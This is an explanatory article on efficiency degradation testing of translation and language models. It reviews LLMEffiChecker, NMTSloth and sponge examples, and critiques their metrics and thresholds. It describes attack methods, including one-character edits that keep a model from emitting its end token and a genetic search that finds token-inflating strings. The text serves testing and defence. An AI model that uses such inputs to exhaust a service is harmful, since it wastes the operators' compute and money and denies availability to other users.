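# Efficiency degradation testing of neural machine translation and large language models

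## How a model decides when to stop, and what its output costs

Efficiency degradation testing is a branch of software testing that looks for inputs that make a translation model or a large language model do far more work than similar inputs do, which takes more time, energy and money. Feng, Han and colleagues give an example in *LLMEffiChecker* (2024), which presents a testing tool of that name. They used Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available models, to send a German sentence to a German-to-English model from Helsinki-NLP, a university research group. The translation took 0.876 seconds. After they inserted one letter into one word, it took 20.382 seconds, about 23 times as long. A similar one-letter change increased the running time of Salesforce's code-writing model, CodeGen, from 0.584 to 9.133 seconds.

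Each example is a single pair of timings on a hosted service, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, the two German sentences are almost the same length, and nothing in their wording shows that one takes longer to process. The difference arises while the model generates its output.

Testers of translation software had been making such small changes for years to check correctness. Their tools alter a character or a word (a perturbation) in an ordinary sentence (the seed input) and check whether the translation goes wrong. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of LLMEffiChecker and the first paper to print the German example, kept the perturbations but searched for the longest output instead of a wrong one. The older tools were poor at this. Chen and colleagues ran four of them against a Helsinki-NLP model, and none lengthened the computation by as much as 20%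 on average. Meanwhile, security researchers had developed attacks on a model's efficiency, including sponge examples (inputs that push a model's energy use or response time as high as possible) and attacks on networks that normally skip part of their computation on easy inputs. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) groups all of these as attacks on a system's availability rather than on the correctness of its answers.

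### The decoding loop

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The three translation models that Chen and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,100 to 65,001 tokens. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model reads it. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is split into several. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) show the surname Elabdellaoui split into six ("E", "lab", "d", "ell", "a" and "oui").

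An encoder-decoder model, such as Google's T5 or the Helsinki-NLP translators, has two parts. The encoder turns the whole source text into an internal representation, and the decoder writes the output from that representation. Decoder-only models, such as those in the GPT series, have no separate encoder. They treat the prompt and their own output as one growing text and repeatedly predict what comes next. Most chat models are decoder-only.

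Both designs write their output in the same loop:

1. The program hands the decoder a start token or, in a decoder-only model, the prompt.
2. The model runs once and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This run is one decoding step.
3. The program picks one token on the basis of those probabilities.
4. If that token is the end token (EOS, for "end of sequence"), the loop stops. If not, the program adds the token to the output and goes back to step 2, unless the output has reached a configured maximum length, the output cap.

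The loop can therefore end in two ways, and only the end token depends on the text. Nothing in the loop checks whether a translation is complete. The end token is an ordinary vocabulary entry, and the output ends when the program picks it. Training makes the end token likely after a finished sentence, but this can fail on unusual inputs.

A simplified calculation shows how sensitive output length is to the end token's probability. If that probability were 5% at every step, outputs would average 20 tokens. At 0.5%, they would average 200, and about one in thirteen would still be running after 512 steps. In a real model the probability varies from step to step, but a perturbation that lowers it still makes outputs longer on average.

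### Picking the next token

The simplest rule for step 3 is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Chat services more often draw the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. The model produces a raw score for each token. The program divides every score by the temperature *T* and converts the results into probabilities, so that a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If there are two candidates with scores of 2 and 0, the first has an 88% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. As *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

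Temperature has no fixed effect on output length. A low temperature makes stopping nearly certain if the end token is already the most probable next token, and very unlikely if another token is. With sampling, the same prompt can produce outputs of quite different lengths on different runs.

Translation systems have traditionally used a third rule, beam search, which Koehn and Knowles describe. The program keeps a short list of partial translations instead of committing to one token. It extends each of them with several possible next tokens, adds up the scores along each path (usually logarithms of probabilities), and drops all but the best few. The number it keeps is the beam size. A larger beam lets the program consider more translations but requires more computation per step.

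Koehn and Knowles found that translation quality peaks and then falls as the beam widens, with the best beam size anywhere from 4 to about 30 depending on the language pair, and that the main cause of the decline is shorter output. Short translations have an advantage because each added token multiplies in another probability below one, so a translation's total score can only drop as it grows. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives the example of an English sentence about rowers for which the empty translation, consisting of only the end token, scores −10.1. The correct translation falls below that score by the third step. A greedy search drops the empty translation immediately because it ranks 622nd at the first step, but a wide enough beam would keep it and return it. Dividing scores by length reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

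Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search guaranteed to find the model's highest-scoring translation. On a standard English-German test set, the model scored the empty translation highest for more than half of the sentences. Beam search usually missed the highest-scoring translation even with a beam of 100, which is a large part of why it works.

The same kind of model can still run on for hundreds of tokens, because total scores only matter for the candidates that the search keeps. If the end token never ranks among the best few continuations, the search has no finished translation to choose, and the loop continues to the cap. Chen and colleagues tried beam sizes from 1 to 5 and could lengthen outputs at every setting, slightly more so at 1. They attributed the difference to a smaller search space and a smoother path for their search method. The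 bias towards short output would also contribute to it, though they did not test for this.

### Prefill, the key-value cache and a simple cost model

Before it can write anything, the model has to read the prompt, a stage called prefill. Most current models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another through an operation called attention. For each token the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and blends in the matching values. Prefill computes the keys and values of all prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. The serving program then holds on to them in the key-value cache, so that each further decoding step computes a key and a value for the newest token only and looks up the rest. (In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder's single pass over the source text plays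 the part of prefill.)

Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on data that is already loaded, so its speed is limited by how fast the processor can calculate. A decoding step does little arithmetic but has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce a single token, so its speed is limited by the memory. For a model with 8 billion four-byte weights, each token requires moving about 32 gigabytes.

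This leads to a cost model that appears, with minor variations, all over the literature; *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) has it in this form:

time ≈ prefill time + output tokens × time per output token

In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) replayed 10,000 conversations that end in a "thank you" on Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They ran it on one Nvidia H100 processor, one request at a time, and fitted formulas for both stages. Each extra output token adds about 26 milliseconds and each extra prompt token about 0.32, a ratio of roughly 80 to 1. The table applies their formulas to four requests.

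| Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Prefill (s) | Decoding (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.18 | 6.52 | 6.70 |
| 20,000 | 250 | 11.06 | 8.13 | 19.19 |

Adding 1,500 tokens to the prompt adds half a second, while adding 230 tokens to the output adds six seconds. An output token therefore takes about 80 times as long as an input token, though this ratio is specific to this model and hardware. For vision-language models on small devices, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports a ratio of at least ten.

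Energy use rises with time, but not proportionally. Delavande and colleagues recorded an average power draw of 684 watts during prefill and 293 watts during decoding. From the first row of the table to the third, time increases tenfold and energy, at those rates, increases about eightfold.

The German example also fits the cost model. That Helsinki-NLP model's configuration allowed up to 512 tokens. Feng and colleagues do not report the slow translation's length, but if it reached that limit, each token took about 40 milliseconds. At that speed, 0.876 seconds is enough for about 22 tokens, a normal length for a sentence.

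### Where the cost model fails

Chen and colleagues, and later Feng and colleagues, assert that output length determines a model's efficiency "instead of the input". This is nearly true for single sentences but not for long prompts, where prefill takes longer than decoding, as the last row of the table suggests. Attention compares every prompt token with the ones before it, so part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. *The Real Cost of Context* (Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Mistral-Small-2603 with prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and outputs of 500 to 2,000. Its fitted formulas for time and energy need terms for prompt length, its square, and prompt length multiplied by output length. The paper was written with AI agents in mind, which repeatedly feed conversation histories, documents and the results of earlier steps back into the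 model. For such uses, counting only output tokens misses a good part of the time and energy used.

The time per output token also varies. Each decoding step reads the whole key-value cache, which grows with the prompt and the output so far, and a busy server handles several requests in one batch. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) therefore models the time per output token as *d* + *eB* + *fBx*, where *B* is the number of requests in the batch, *x* is the prompt length, and *d*, *e* and *f* are constants to estimate for each system. The dependence on prompt length comes from attention, so it does not apply to all language models. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) studies a recurrent design without such a cache and predicts that its step time will not depend on prompt length.

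Caching and queueing can also mislead a tester who measures running time. Many servers keep the cache from earlier prompts, and *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that prefill time rises linearly with the number of *uncached* tokens. A second run of the same prompt may therefore look faster only because of the cache. Krupp and colleagues put a random string at the start of every prompt to prevent this. A request may also have to wait before prefill begins. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) counts this scheduling delay as a separate stage of a request, and it depends on the other users of the system. Neither effect changes the number of decoding steps, which is a good reason to report that number alongside the time in seconds.

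### The caps of 2022 and 2023

If the end token does not appear, the output cap determines how much computation a request uses. In January 2022, Chen and colleagues collected the 1,455 translation models on Hugging Face. They obtained 1,438 configuration files, of which 1,400 set a maximum length, with values from 20 to 1,024. The cap was between 500 and 600 in 1,370 files. The paper reports this as 97.86%, which is the share of the 1,400 files with a cap, not of all 1,455 models. None of the files limited running time, although Hugging Face's software allows such a limit.

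Eight of the ten most downloaded models came from Helsinki-NLP, and all eight had a cap of 512. The survey counts models, many of which probably inherited one group's default, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

Feng and colleagues repeated the survey on a larger scale, covering models that turn text into text for any purpose and using download figures from November 2023. Of the 20,543 configuration files they collected, 14,266 set a maximum length, from 8 to 16,896 tokens, and again none set a time limit. They report that 63.44% of the models had caps above 300, but don't say whether that is a share of the files with a cap or of all the files. The first would be about 9,050 models, and the second about 13,030, or 91% of those with a cap. But only two of the ten most downloaded models had caps above 300, and GPT-2, the most downloaded, had a cap of 50.

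The remaining 6,277 files set no maximum length. For these, Hugging Face's software used a default of 20 tokens, which is too few for most purposes. In a decoder-only model, this limit included the prompt, so a prompt of more than 20 tokens left no room for an answer. Feng and colleagues consider a missing value a likely bug.

### Why not a smaller cap?

Both papers reject a low cap on output length as a solution. Their evidence is the length of human translations in MultiUN, a collection of United Nations documents in seven languages.

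| Language pair | Median length | 90th percentile | Longest | Range of length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 24 | 52 | 97 | 0.50–3.00 |
| Chinese to English | 41 | 87 | 179 | 0.90–8.26 |
| Chinese to Spanish | 40 | 87 | 176 | 0.75–8.50 |
| Chinese to French | 41 | 88 | 178 | 0.74–8.29 |
| Chinese to Russian | 42 | 90 | 180 | 0.62–13.75 |

The last column compares the lengths of the source sentence and its translation. (The running text of both papers gives the range 0.62 to 13.75 for French and English. According to their own table it belongs to Chinese and Russian.)

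The argument is that legitimate translations vary so much in length that a low cap would cut good ones short. For example, a limit of 42 would cut off the ends of half the Russian translations. A high cap adds no computation on ordinary inputs, because the model produces the end token long before reaching the cap. Developers therefore set a high cap to guard against outputs that never end.

This is a convincing argument against a cap near the median, but it does not justify 512. The longest translation in the table has 180 units, so a cap of 200 would have truncated none of them and would have stopped a runaway output after about two fifths of the steps. That estimate is uncertain because neither paper states whether the lengths are in words or in a particular model's tokens, and the same sentences could be longer in tokens. The ratios make a better case against a cap that scales with the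 input. Three times the source length would be enough for French to English, but Chinese to Russian would need almost 14 times, which would allow 550 units for a 40-unit source sentence, more than the fixed cap.

### Caps in current systems

Those configuration files are now dated. They describe sentence translators and mostly small models, with a cap included in the download. In the setup that Krupp and colleagues used in 2026, the cap is a parameter of each request. Both vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and the commercial service of the French company Mistral accept this parameter. Krupp and colleagues used it to cut outputs off at lengths between 500 and 2,000 tokens. On their own server, they also set a maximum model length of 220,000 tokens, which the prompt and the output share.

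A test result from such a system therefore means little without the settings used to produce it. The same model, given the same 10,000-token prompt, might have to stop after 500 tokens for one caller and have room for 210,000 more for another.

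## Measuring degradation against ordinary variation

Feng and colleagues write the search for slow inputs as an optimisation problem. Starting from a seed input *x*, the tool looks for the perturbation δ that makes the model run the most decoding steps, within a limit ε on the size of the perturbation:

Δ = argmax over δ of steps(*x* + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

The plus sign stands for an edit to the text. In the experiments, ε is 1, 2 or 3, and the tool makes one edit per round. An edit can change a character, replace a token with any other token, or replace a word with another that fits the sentence's grammar.

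The limit restricts the number of edits but not how much they change the meaning. In the paper's example, the seed is "Do you know who Rie Miyazawa is?". Replacing "know" with "remember" counts as one edit, and so does replacing "you" with "Hello", which produces a sentence nobody would write. The second kind of edit would tell a tester little about how a service handles typing errors.

The objective counts steps because the count is the same on fast and slow machines. The count also has a known upper limit, the output cap, so the search cannot improve on an output that reaches it.

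### Steps, time and energy

The basic measure compares the perturbed input *x*′ with its own seed:

increase in steps = (steps(*x*′) − steps(*x*)) / steps(*x*) × 100%

The formulas for time and energy have the same form. A 100% increase means twice the work, so a rise from 20 tokens to 200 is a 900% increase, or a factor of ten.

The average of these increases over many seeds depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one edit lengthens an output from 10 tokens to 200 and another leaves an output at 100. Averaging the two percentage increases gives 950%, but the average length rises from 55 to 150, an increase of only 173%. Feng and colleagues define their measures on average counts, which suggests the second method. Under that method, their largest average, 3,918% for a Helsinki-NLP translator with a cap of 512 tokens, would require ordinary translations to average fewer than 13 tokens. That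 is short for the sentences they print as examples, so they may have used the first method, which gives short seeds a lot of influence.

They measured energy through two interfaces. RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) reports the energy use of Intel processors, and NVML, Nvidia's management library, reports that of Nvidia graphics processors. They averaged three runs on an Intel Xeon and an Nvidia A4500. Both interfaces measure the whole processor rather than a single request, so the machine should be doing nothing else during a test.

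How a program reads the graphics processor's energy use also matters. Nvidia processors since the Volta generation have a hardware counter of total energy, which a program can read before and after a run, according to *Energy Measurement*, part of the documentation for the open-source tool llenergymeasure. On older processors, the program has to sample the power draw repeatedly and add up the results. The profiling software described in Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* takes a reading every 50 milliseconds. At that rate, an ordinary translation lasting 0.2 seconds would get four readings and a slow one lasting 5 seconds would get a hundred. The relative error would be larger for the ordinary run, whose energy is the denominator of the ratio between the two.

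Time is noisy too, even after averaging. In one test by Feng and colleagues, on AllenAI's English-German translator, two character edits per sentence raised the number of steps by 84% on average. Time on the graphics processor rose by 98% and energy on the main processor by 132%, but time on the main processor rose by 936%. Given the other three increases, the edits are very unlikely to have caused that last one, and something else probably slowed the machine down. Energy on the graphics processor adds little information in most rows because it follows time almost exactly (596.49% against 595.88% in one case). The step count is therefore the best evidence that an input caused extra work, while time and energy measure the effect of that work on a particular machine.

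### The success ratio and its threshold

Since ordinary outputs also differ in length, a tester needs a rule for when an increase is large enough to count. Feng and colleagues use a degradation success ratio, the share of test inputs for which

steps(*x*′) − steps(*x*) ≥ λ × MSE

MSE is the mean squared error of the step counts of seeds with the same input length as *x*, and λ sets how strict the test is. The paper reports an average success ratio of 72.32% at λ = 3. It justifies setting λ to 3 by stating that 99.73% of inputs fall within three times the MSE.

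The 99.73% figure is the share of values in a normal distribution that lie within three standard deviations of the mean, not three MSEs. The paper does not say which prediction the "error" refers to, but if it is the average length for that input length, the MSE is the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, so the left side of the inequality is in steps and the right side is in steps squared.

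| Standard deviation (steps) | 3 × standard deviation | 3 × MSE | The MSE bar in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 15 |
| 8 | 24 | 192 | 24 |
| 15 | 45 | 675 | 45 |

The two rules agree only when the standard deviation is one step. At a standard deviation of 5, the printed formula requires 75 extra steps, while the 99.73% rule requires 15. At 8, the formula requires 192, which is impossible for an ordinary output of 44 tokens under a cap of 200, because that output can grow by only 156. At 15, no output could meet the formula's requirement, even under a cap of 512.

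The results don't show whether Chen and colleagues applied the formula as printed. On a Portuguese translator from the Brazilian university UNICAMP, with a cap of 200, every version of the tool had a success ratio above 50% at λ = 5. Under the printed formula, that requires a standard deviation below about 6.3 steps for those inputs, which is plausible for sentences of equal length. The README published with the NMTSloth code lists one script for counting steps and another for measuring time and energy, but doesn't explain how the success ratio is calculated. Anyone reproducing the figure should check whether the calculation includes a square root.

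The error probably does not exaggerate the tool's success, because translations of equally long sentences usually vary by more than one token, and in those cases the printed formula is the stricter of the two. But the 72.32% figure has no fixed meaning, since the same λ sets a threshold of 15 standard deviations for one group of sentences and 24 for another.

Taking the square root would not be enough, because output lengths are not normally distributed. The translation lengths that Feng and colleagues collected from United Nations documents show this. From Chinese to Russian, the median ratio of translation length to source length is 2.25, the 10th percentile is 1.60 and the 90th is 5.00. In a normal distribution those two percentiles would be equally far from the median, but here one is 0.65 below it and the other 2.75 above. Long translations are much more common than a normal distribution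 would predict, and a limit of three standard deviations would flag too many of them. (For an arbitrary distribution, mathematics guarantees only that 88.9% of values lie within that limit.)

The groups can also be very small. If only one of the 1,000 seeds has a certain length, the MSE for that length is zero, and every edit that doesn't shorten the output passes. The same is true for all seeds at λ = 0, so even an edit that leaves the length unchanged counts as a success. Feng and colleagues observe that the older correctness-testing tools sometimes exceed 50% at λ = 0 and interpret this as a sign that some of the tools' inputs need more computation, but some of those successes could be ties.

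A percentile threshold avoids most of these problems. The tester runs a few hundred ordinary inputs of the same kind and length as the test inputs, finds the length that only 1% of their outputs exceed, and counts the test outputs that are longer. This method doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution, and the threshold is in tokens.

### Matching the ordinary inputs

Gu and colleagues use a ratio where Feng and colleagues use a percentage. Their amplification factor is

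AF = *M*(test input) / median of *M* over matched ordinary inputs

where *M* can be steps, time, energy or another measure of work. If the test input is an edited seed, the seed itself takes the place of the median. In that case an increase of *p*% is a factor of 1 + *p*/100.

Prompts that a tool writes from scratch have no seed to compare with, so their output length is compared with the median for ordinary requests. Suppose that five ordinary requests produce 20, 25, 30, 40 and 400 tokens, and the test prompt produces 300. That is 10 times the median of 30, but only 2.9 times the mean, which the one long answer raises to 103. A tester who compared the prompt with a single ordinary request could report a factor between 0.75 and 15, depending on the request.

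The ordinary inputs must run on the same model and hardware, with the same decoding settings, batch size and number of simultaneous requests. Gu and colleagues also group them by type of task and by ordinary output length. Decoding settings matter because they can change the length of ordinary outputs. Feng and colleagues, for example, stopped CodeGen's output at the end token and also wherever it began a new function, class, comment or condition. This is common in tests of code generation, and it keeps ordinary outputs short. Without the extra stopping rules, ordinary outputs could be longer, and the same slow output would then count as a smaller increase.

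Gu and colleagues add three rules for reporting, which they say published studies often break. One is that testers must not use the quantity under attack to choose the ordinary inputs. If a prompt produces 400 tokens and the tester compares it with ordinary prompts that also produce about 400, the factor is about 1 and the comparison shows no slowdown.

Timing one slow input a hundred times shows how much the measured time varies for that input, but not how often the search succeeds. The number of independent results is the number of seeds, which in Feng and colleagues' experiments was 1,000 for most models and at most 427 for CodeGen.

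When the tester divides every test result by the same median, the resulting factors describe how the test results vary but not how much the result for each input changed. The tester should therefore not present them as a distribution of before-and-after ratios.

If the ordinary median is zero, the factor is undefined. Gu and colleagues advise reporting the absolute change instead of adding a small number to avoid dividing by zero. When the denominator is very small, they advise reporting it next to the factor.

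### The ceiling

If an ordinary output has *n* tokens and the cap is *C*, the largest possible increase is (*C* − *n*)/*n*. For an ordinary length of 44 and a cap of 200, that is 156/44, or 354.55%. Feng and colleagues list maximum results on CodeGen for six versions of their tool, each tested with one, two and three edits. Of these 18 entries, 17 are 354.55%, and the other is 325.53%, the largest possible increase for an ordinary length of 47.

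The other models follow the same pattern. The last column of this table gives the lengths that reproduce each model's largest increase.

| Model | Stated cap | Largest increase in steps | Lengths that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 12,700% | 4 → 512 |
| MarianMT | 512 | 6,300% | 8 → 512 |
| UNICAMP | 200 | 4,900% | 4 → 200 |
| Flan-T5 | 300 | 2,757.14% | 7 → 200 |
| T5 | 200 | 1,816.67% | 6 → 115 |
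| FairSeq | 200 | 1,328.57% | 14 → 200 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1,233.33% | 15 → 200 |
| LaMini-GPT | 200 | 1,076.47% | 17 → 200 |
| CodeGen | 200 | 354.55% | 44 → 200 |

In seven of the nine rows, the output that set the record was exactly as long as the stated cap, but the other two rows do not fit their stated caps. With a cap of 300, Flan-T5's 2,757.14% would require an ordinary output of 10.5 tokens, which is not a whole number, whereas a cap of 200 would fit an ordinary output of 7 tokens. For T5, five entries fit a limit of 115 tokens or a multiple of it, and none fits 200. The paper does not explain the mismatches, and the experiment may have used settings other than those listed.

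The Helsinki-NLP translator and CodeGen failed in the same way, by never producing the end token. The translator looks 36 times as vulnerable in the table because of the cap and the length of the seed's ordinary output.

The cap also hides differences between tools. On CodeGen, all four correctness-testing tools also found at least one input that ran to the 200-token cap. Their maximum increases were 334.78% for three of them (from 46 tokens to 200) and 189.86% for the fourth (from 69 to 200). The tools differ more clearly in their averages. Replacing one token with LLMEffiChecker raised CodeGen's step count by 182% on average, against 78% for the best of the four. LLMEffiChecker's average was the same with two or three edits, presumably because the first edit had already achieved all that the search could.

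### Prompt tokens in the count

On CodeGen and LaMini-GPT, time rises far more than the number of steps. The largest increases on CodeGen are 354.55% in steps and about 1,749% in CPU time. With one replaced token, LaMini-GPT's steps rise by 369% on average and its time by 2,539%. On Flan-T5 the two increases are nearly equal, at 1,210% and 1,230%.

CodeGen and LaMini-GPT are the only decoder-only models among the nine. As Feng and colleagues mention in their survey of configuration files, such models return the prompt as part of the output. If their count of steps is the length of the returned text, it includes prompt tokens, which need no decoding steps. For a prompt of *P* tokens and an ordinary answer of *m* tokens, the two ways of counting give different ceilings:

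with the prompt: (*C* − *P* − *m*) / (*P* + *m*)

without the prompt: (*C* − *P* − *m*) / *m*

A prompt of 35 tokens with an answer of 9 would explain both CodeGen figures almost exactly. The total would grow from 44 tokens to 200, an increase of 354.55%, and the answer from 9 to 165, an increase of 1,733%. For LaMini-GPT, a prompt of 16 tokens with an answer of 1 would fit. The total would grow from 17 tokens to 200, an increase of 1,076.47%, and the answer from 1 to 184, an increase of 18,300%, which is close to the paper's two largest increases in time for that model, 18,319% and 18,081%.

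This reconstruction assumes that the largest increases in steps and time come from the same input and that reading the prompt takes little time. It is still a likely explanation, because the two close matches occur on exactly the two models where the problem should arise. The published step increases for these models would then be too low. The time increases would be real, but the largest would come from a model that wrote one token for the original input and 183 more after the edit. That one-token baseline is the kind of small denominator that Gu and colleagues want authors to report.

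### Measures without a baseline

The cap-hit rate is the share of outputs that reach the cap without an end token. It does not depend on the length of the seed's output. If 720 of 1,000 test inputs produce outputs that reach the cap, the rate is 72% whether the seeds' outputs had 4 tokens or 44. The rate does depend on the cap, so a tester also needs to measure it on ordinary inputs, using enough of them for a reliable estimate. If none of 50 ordinary inputs produces an output that reaches the cap, the true rate for ordinary inputs could still be as high as about 6%.

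For chat models, where the cap varies from request to request, testers can use the over-generation factor, which is the number of output tokens divided by the model's context window. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, including both prompt and output, that the model can process at once. An output of 4,000 tokens has a factor of 0.98 in a window of 4,096 and 0.03 in one of 128,000. The factor measures how close an output came to filling the window, and it can exceed 1 only if the software discards old tokens to continue generating. A high factor does not establish degradation, because the user may have asked for a long output, such as a story.

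### Choosing the longest candidate

In its last step, LLMEffiChecker runs every candidate perturbation through the model and keeps the one with the longest output. Of the four tools it is compared with, two look for translations whose structure or wording changes when it shouldn't, one looks for an output entirely different from the original, and one looks for a low score on a standard measure of translation quality.

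Keeping the longest output raises the score even if the edits have no systematic effect on length. Suppose that the output length for every edited sentence is drawn from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 40 tokens and a standard deviation of 10. The longest of ten outputs then averages 55 tokens, and the longest of a hundred averages 65, which is 63% above the mean from selection alone. The chance of at least one output exceeding the mean by more than three standard deviations is about 1 in 740 with a single candidate, 13% with a hundred, and 74% with a thousand.

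Rare failures, unlike ordinary variation of this kind, can produce an output five or ten times as long. If one random edit in a hundred makes a model generate output up to the length cap, a tool that tries a hundred random edits on each seed will find such a case for 63% of its seeds, without using any information about which words matter.

The slow inputs are still real. With greedy decoding or beam search, the input a tool selected will normally produce the same long output again. With sampling, the output may have been long by chance, so the tester should run the selected input again several times and report only the new runs. Selection does undermine comparisons between tools. They can show that a sophisticated search beats a simple one only if the simple one can also try the same number of candidates and keep the one with the longest output. Feng and colleagues report how long their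 own tool takes per input but not how long the other four take, saying that those tools do not degrade efficiency.

Gu and colleagues ask that every amplification factor be reported along with the attacker's access to the model and the effort spent, including failed attempts. Most of the papers they surveyed report only the effect on the victim.

### Comparing factors between papers

The same output can give very different figures depending on the measure. Suppose a test input produces 480 tokens and its seed produces 24. The amplification factor is 20 relative to the seed, but 8 relative to similar requests if their median is 60 tokens. If reading the prompt takes 0.6 seconds and generating each token takes 25 milliseconds, the time rises from 1.2 to 12.6 seconds, a factor of 10.5. Relative to a context window of 4,096 tokens, the over-generation factor is 0.12.

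Published figures differ in more than the formula. Some are averages and others are the single best case, and they come from different models, caps and hardware, and from tools with different access to the model. Gu and colleagues therefore leave each result in its original unit. Figures can also be inconsistent within a paper. Gu and colleagues found that one study on overloading image-recognition systems reports a more than 300-fold rise in the number of candidate objects in its text, but about 188-fold in its table.

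Ranking tools requires using the same model, seeds, settings and number of candidates for each. For a result that isn't part of a ranking, the most useful figures are the ordinary and test output lengths in tokens and the cap, because a reader can calculate most other measures of output length from them.

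## Inputs that split into many tokens

An edit can keep the number of characters in a text the same but make the tokenizer split it into more tokens. The model then has more input to process before it generates any output.

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression technique. BPE starts with single characters, then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a collection of text and adds the result to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates this with the string "she_shakes_shoes", in which underscores stand for spaces. The first merge joins "s" and "h", which occur together three times. The second joins "_" and "sh", and the third joins "e" and "s".

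To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order. The word "_shoes" splits into three tokens ("_sh", "o" and "es"). A typo that swaps two letters gives "_hsoes", which also has six characters but splits into five tokens ("_", "h", "s", "o" and "es") because the first two merges no longer apply.

Real tokenizers learn tens of thousands of merges from far more text, but still too few to cover most rare words. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) drew 10,000 words at random from an English lexical database and measured 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or two to three tokens per word. As they replaced more of an essay's characters at random, the number of characters per token fell exponentially. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show that the 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" splits into 4 tokens. One wrong letter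 raises the count to 7, and a 16-character string of letters alternating with slashes splits into 16.

There is a limit to how many tokens an input can split into. Most current tokenizers build tokens from the 256 possible bytes instead of from characters, so they can use bytes for any character without its own token. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores an English letter in one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter in two, most characters of Asian scripts in three and most emoji in four. A byte-level tokenizer therefore cannot produce more tokens than the text has bytes, unless it rewrites the text first. At the common rule of thumb of four characters per token, 50 characters of English make about 12 tokens. Unusual strings of English letters and punctuation could raise that to 50, and four-byte characters to 200, so the growth is at most about 16-fold. Only the output cap limits the length of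 the output, which helps to explain the results of the sponge study.

### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues asked whether inputs of the same length could make a model use very different amounts of energy. They identified two ways to increase a language model's energy use, more input tokens and more output tokens. Their third method was to reduce activation sparsity. Many networks replace negative intermediate values with zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves fewer zeros uses more energy.

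They used a genetic search, a method that later tools apply to current chat models, to look for inputs that take a lot of computation to process. The search starts with a pool of random strings and scores each one. One version scores them by an estimate of the number of operations, which requires access to the model, and the other uses only measured time or energy. The highest-scoring 10% become parents. The program joins the left half of one parent to the right half of another, sometimes swaps the two halves, changes some of the text at random, and scores the new pool. Most searches levelled off within 100 rounds, although the main experiments ran for 1,000 with a pool of 1,000. Without being programmed to do so, the search came to insert backslashes, which break words into more tokens.

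The tests ran on an Intel Xeon processor, an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti graphics processor and a simulated chip that skips zeros. The table gives the results on the graphics processor relative to those for natural text of the same length. In the first three tasks, the RoBERTa model judges grammar, compares the meaning of two sentences, or works out what a pronoun refers to.

| Task | Input size | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
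|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (CoLA) | 50 | 1.86× | 2.06× | 1.27× |
| Sentence meaning (MNLI) | 50 | 1.95× | 2.16× | 1.30× |
| Pronouns (WSC) | 50 | 13.50× | 26.64× | 20.56× |
| English to French, 2014 | 15 | 2.72× | 4.32× | 3.89× |
| English to German, 2016 | 15 | 1.55× | 27.84× | 24.18× |
| English to German, 2018 | 15 | 1.36× | 30.81× | 26.49× |
| English to Russian, 2019 | 15 | 2.76× | 26.43× | 22.85× |

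RoBERTa does not generate text, so output tokens cannot explain its results. In the grammar and sentence-meaning tasks, extra input tokens roughly doubled energy use, and random text increased it almost as much as the inputs found by the search.

For the three German and Russian translators, random text used at most 2.8 times as much energy as natural text, while the sponge examples found by the search used 26 to 31 times as much. On the simulated chip, these sponge examples used about 48,000 to 50,000 millijoules each, with a standard deviation below 0.1, whereas natural sentences averaged under 2,000 with a standard deviation of 300 to 600. Such uniform energy use is hard to explain unless every output had the same number of steps, so the outputs probably ran to the length cap. The French translator's sponge examples varied much more and raised the energy only about fourfold, so most of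 its outputs probably stopped earlier.

Neither explanation fits the pronoun result. The same kind of model needed only twice the energy on the other two tasks at the same input size, so longer input alone probably does not explain a factor of 26. Shumailov and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that the program runs the model separately for each phrase the pronoun might refer to, and strange text changes how many such phrases it finds.

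Sparsity contributed little. Shumailov and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, where the simulated chip used 1 to 3% more energy. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip arbitrary zeros.

The researchers also took sponge examples found on the 2016 German translator and ran them on the other three. The graphics processor's energy use rose by factors of 1.75 to 2.81, close to the effect of random text in the table. This suggests that the extra input tokens carried over but the runaway output mostly did not.

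#### The translation service

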